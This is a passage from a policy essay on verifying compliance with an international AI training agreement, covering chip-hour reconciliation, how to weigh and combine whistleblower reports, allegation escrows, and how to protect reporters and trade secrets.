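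Faulty memory alone would not explain a gap of 350,000. If each team's figure could be wrong by up to 10%, the total would be off by at most 115,000. A typical error would be about 60,000, because some of the mistakes would cancel out.

If the verifier compares hours with hours, it needs to guess utilization only to judge how serious a gap might be. If companies declared only FLOP, the verifier would have to assume a utilization figure. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier who wants to leave no room for cheating would assume the chips run very efficiently. An honest company whose chips ran less efficiently would then seem to have done more computation than it could account for. They suggest assuming the best efficiency companies can achieve in practice, and helping companies reach it.

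Once the verifier has made its corrections, it can ask the company to explain the rest. The draft agreement gives a government five days to clarify a concern that another government has raised. If the explanation is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues recommend a focused investigation, with more interviews and more random checks at the site. Because this would be a nuisance, honest companies have a reason to keep good records. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the company switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

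The verifier can use the four figures to expose a false declaration about known teams, but not to find a fifth team that nobody mentioned. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA similarly distinguishes between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. To check completeness, the verifier could start from the hardware. If technicians report 2,000 chips in the building, those chips could have supplied 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The four teams account for 1.15 million. The other 290,000 chip-hours may have been idle time, or somebody else may have used them, and power records could help show which.

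### How separate reports add up

Some reports are suspicious on their own. To combine them, the verifier multiplies the odds of a breach by each report's likelihood ratio in turn. If each has a likelihood ratio of 6, as in the earlier example, the probability rises as follows:

| Independent reports | Odds of a breach | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| One | 12 to 98 | 11% |
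| Two | 72 to 98 | 42% |
| Three | 432 to 98 | 82% |

Three reports that would each justify only a look through the files could therefore together justify a challenge inspection.

The multiplication works only if the reports are independent both among companies in breach and among compliant companies. Within each group, one report must not make another more likely.

The 82% estimate also assumes that the verifier was listening for only those three signs. Suppose it was listening for five signs that the suspected way of cheating tends to produce, and heard nothing about two of them. At the reporting rates used earlier, staff fail to report each sign in 40% of breaches and 90% of compliant years. Each missing report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and two of them lower the estimate from 82% to about 47%. A verifier whose guide listed many signs, but who counted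 only the reports that arrived, would eventually have three reports against every honest company.

The gap in the chip-hours appears only when someone adds the reported figures and compares the total with the declaration. Multiplying likelihood ratios would have missed it. A report of 310,000 is about as likely from an honest company as from a dishonest one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1, and multiplying four such ratios still gives about 1. A verifier therefore needs people or software to check whether facts are consistent with each other, as well as a way to weigh suspicions.

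### Reports that repeat one another

Suppose three technicians report unregistered chips in building 3, but two of them only heard about the chips from the first at lunch. If people who hear such a rumor report it in 90% of cases with a breach and 75% of cases without one, the second and third reports each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Together, the three reports raise the probability of a breach to about 15%, compared with 82% if they were independent.

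Witnesses who have never met can also be misled by the same mistake. If a clerk forgot to send the latest update to the register, technicians in three buildings could each truthfully report unlisted chips. Reports of different kinds are more persuasive because a single innocent cause is unlikely to explain unlisted chips, a checkpoint missing from an approval and a relabeled job all at once.

To test for a shared source, the verifier can ask each person whether they saw the chips or heard about them, and if they heard, from whom. It can also ask for details that a rumor would probably leave out, such as which row of racks the chips went into. A shared mistake is especially strong evidence of a common source, for example if 64 chips arrived and two reports both give the number as 46. If many reports arrive the day after a news story, the story may have prompted them.

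The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) denies awards to people whose information did not come from their own knowledge or analysis, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A similar rule would give staff less reason to repeat rumors for money. Rumors are still worth tracing, because the person who started one may have seen the chips.

These tests are much harder to apply to anonymous reports, several of which may come from one person. An anonymous channel should at least let the verifier send questions back.

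### Where to keep a fragment until another arrives

Suppose a technician mentions in March that 64 chips went into building 3, and an engineer says in September that a job loaded a checkpoint saved there. Each report alone might be too weak to act on. The verifier can connect them only if it has kept the first report.

The simplest arrangement is an office that files every report, however weak, by the building, model, job number and date it concerns. Beri and Baker want adequate staff and funding for "tip-sifting," and searching old reports would add to that work. A report could still be useful years later, as the plutonium traces in South Korea were.

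The office would need to reward people for partial reports, too. The SEC divides an award among people who contributed to the same case, based partly on how significant their information was and when they sent it. In fiscal 2025, a group that jointly exposed their employer's misrepresentations received more than $4.5 million. Under a similar rule, the technician could receive a share of an award for a March report that seemed useless at the time.

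The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create an Information Consolidation division to receive declarations, findings from national intelligence agencies and reports from whistleblowers. Its analysts could then compare a technician's report with a satellite image and the chip register. The governing council could use their analysis to decide whether to request more information, propose a challenge inspection or drop the matter.

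The draft has a serious flaw for anyone who wants to report a breach by their own government. One clause requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, the second clause would require the body to give each government even the reports about its own secret training runs. The parties could fix this by exempting names and any other details that would identify the reporter.

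The IAEA evaluates each country as a whole. Its analysts compare a country's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. For example, intelligence from member states led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea over undeclared plutonium production.

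An AI verifier could assign a small team of analysts to each large company in the same way. If the team knew that a company had bought 20,000 chips, declared 15,000 and recently leased a warehouse, it would take a technician's report about that warehouse seriously. The team would have to work quickly, since a forbidden run might last only weeks. It might also come to distrust the company and treat every fragment as confirmation. Someone outside the team could rate each new report first to guard against this.

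### Escrows that wait for a match

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a different way to hold reports, designed mainly for complaints of sexual harassment. A victim gives an allegation to a trusted agent, who forwards it to the authorities only after receiving a set number of others against the same person, so nobody has to be the only accuser. People who use the escrow don't know whether anyone else has, so they can't copy an earlier complaint unless they collude. Accounts that agree on the details are therefore strong evidence.

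Ayres and Unkovic also suggest using escrows for whistleblowing, and they describe a "suspicion escrow" for people who are unsure what they have seen. In their example, several friends each suspect that someone is cheating on a spouse, but none of them wants to speak up alone and be wrong. An engineer with doubts about a checkpoint is in a similar position.

The main drawback of an escrow is that a report without a match may never be released. An escrow can therefore reduce the number of useful reports if it attracts people who would otherwise have reported directly to the authorities. Ayres and Unkovic would let people report directly at any time, even after using the escrow. Waiting in escrow could also lose someone a reward. Under the US False Claims Act, for example, only the first person to bring a claim can receive a share of the money. A verifier could avoid this problem by dating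 each claim from the day the person deposited it.

Escrows work poorly when each person sees only part of a breach, because reports of different parts seldom look alike. A harassment escrow can match complaints by the name of the accused, and even then, Ayres and Unkovic expect it to be hard to decide whether two complaints are similar enough. A technician's report about chips and an engineer's report about a checkpoint may have only the company in common. If the agent matched every pair of reports about the same large company, the escrow would offer little protection. Matching by building or model name would work better if both people knew the name. An escrow would never release the four chip-hour figures, because none of them is an allegation.

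A single agent is also an obvious target for pressure or theft. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic version that divides each report among several organizations. Until enough matching reports arrive, only a majority of the organizations working together can read a report or identify its sender. If the United States, China and a neutral body each held a part, any two of them could open a report, but none could do so alone.

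Each person also chooses how many matching reports, including their own, there must be before the system releases theirs. Suppose three people have chosen two, three and five. The system releases nothing, because three reports are too few for the person who chose five. Without that report there are two, which is too few for the person who chose three, and that leaves one, which is too few for the person who chose two. If a fourth person joins and chooses three, the system releases every report except that of the person who chose five. WhoToo, an earlier cryptographic escrow, has one threshold for everyone.

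Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might choose a threshold of 50 or more. That would make sense for corruption that a whole workforce can see. But if only three people could have noticed a checkpoint, a threshold of 50 could never be met, and nobody would hear about it.

A company could file a false report against itself to find out whether anyone else had reported it. Arun and colleagues try to deter this by linking every report to a real identity, which the authorities learn when the escrow releases the report. They assume that the culprit fears the law or public opinion, so the threat of exposure might not deter a company acting on its government's orders. Linking reports to identities also rules out permanent anonymity. To hide who is using the escrow, they suggest that employees register when they join a company, and that the organizations running it file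 meaningless reports at random times.

The evidence that escrows increase reporting comes from Callisto, a simpler system that 13 American universities had adopted for reports of sexual assault. Arun and colleagues report that survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not. But survivors who look for such a website are probably already more willing to report.

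| Arrangement | Who can see a lone report | What it can connect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that files weak reports | The office's staff | Reports that mention the same building, model or job | A theft could expose everyone who ever reported |
| The draft's consolidation division | The division, the United States and China | Reports, declarations and intelligence | The reporter's own government may see the report |
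| Evaluation of a whole company | The analysts assigned to it | Everything known about the company | Analysts may become biased |
| Escrow | Nobody until there is a match | Similar reports | Unlike fragments stay locked away |

An ordinary file with good security and analysts who know each company therefore seems the best place for partial reports. An escrow could be an extra option for people who already suspect a breach but are afraid to report it alone.

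### Loyal staff and missing names

Loyal employees can lie when asked factual questions, and a company can coach them. Coaching is harder when the answers are numbers, because the false figures have to agree with one another and with the declaration, the power bills and the chip register. The verifier can question randomly chosen employees, change some of the questions and talk to former employees. It would still struggle against a small group of vetted people who had prepared together.

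A company may be able to mislead the verifier without any of its staff lying. If four team leaders all read their chip-hours from the same internal dashboard, their reports are effectively one source, which the company controls. The verifier should therefore also ask about things that people did or saw themselves, such as when a job started and how many machines it ran on.

Proposals differ on whether to use lie detectors. Scher lists polygraphs and research into better lie detection as possible measures, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

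The company might also leave key people off its list of staff to interview. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, testing whether each person knows what someone in their role should know, and asking whether the number of staff is normal for the work. If the company sent impostors, one of them might report the deception. These checks work better for researchers than for technicians, who rarely publish anything about their work.

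Asking staff to name their colleagues would help find people the company left off its list of project staff. Suppose 60 people work on a project and the company leaves ten of them off. If each of the other 50 names five colleagues at random, the chance that nobody names a particular missing person is about 1%. The method fails if the missing ten work apart from everyone else, as a secret team probably would.

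AI agents will not be on any list of staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require companies to train agents that do AI engineering to refuse to take part in violations and to try to report them. A company could have that training removed, but whoever removed it would be a potential witness.

### Protecting secrets and the people who reveal them

Ordinary facts can be commercially valuable. For example, the number of chip-hours each team used would show a competitor what the company is working on. Baker and colleagues would allow employees to disclose very little information. Employees could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code.

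For a reconciliation, the verifier could ask for figures to the nearest 10,000 chip-hours and delete them once the total matched. Multi-party computation, the cryptographic technique on which Arun and colleagues build their escrow, could protect the figures further. It lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs without revealing those inputs, so it could add up the four teams' figures and show the verifier only the total. But if the total didn't match, the verifier would have to see the separate figures to find out why.

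A fact can also identify the person who supplied it. If only three people saw a job load a certain checkpoint, and an inspector asks the company about that checkpoint, each of the three becomes a suspect. The inspector could instead ask about 20 jobs, including that one, that 60 people had seen in total. Getting the same fact from a record the company must provide anyway, and then asking about the record, would be safer still. Both methods take time, and neither helps when only one employee knows the fact and no record exists. In that case, the verifier should let the employee decide whether it may use the report.

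### Too many reports

The number of tips an agency receives can be misleading. The SEC received 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The same two had sent nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 tips the year before. Excluding their tips, the total was fairly steady from 2022 to 2024 and may have fallen slightly. Excluding them also changes the ratio mentioned earlier from one award for every 530 tips to about one for every 230. In fiscal 2025, the pair sent about 12,000 of the SEC's roughly 27,000 tips.

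An AI verifier could group reports from the same sender and have one person read them together. The SEC can bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in fiscal 2025. A bar discourages people who want money, but not those who enjoy sending tips. A verifier that stopped reading a persistent sender's reports might miss a true one.

Routine questions create a more predictable workload. If 400 people at each of ten companies answered five questions every quarter, the verifier would receive 80,000 answers a year. Software could compare most of them with the declarations. If 1% failed to match because of honest mistakes, and each mismatch took half a day to resolve, the work would occupy about two inspectors full-time.

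Anonymous reports would be harder to manage, because the verifier could not easily tell which ones came from the same person. A company that wanted to hide a breach could send thousands of plausible reports about its competitors. The verifier could limit the damage by assigning separate staff to the routine answers, so that many anonymous tips would not delay the comparison of chip-hours with the declaration.
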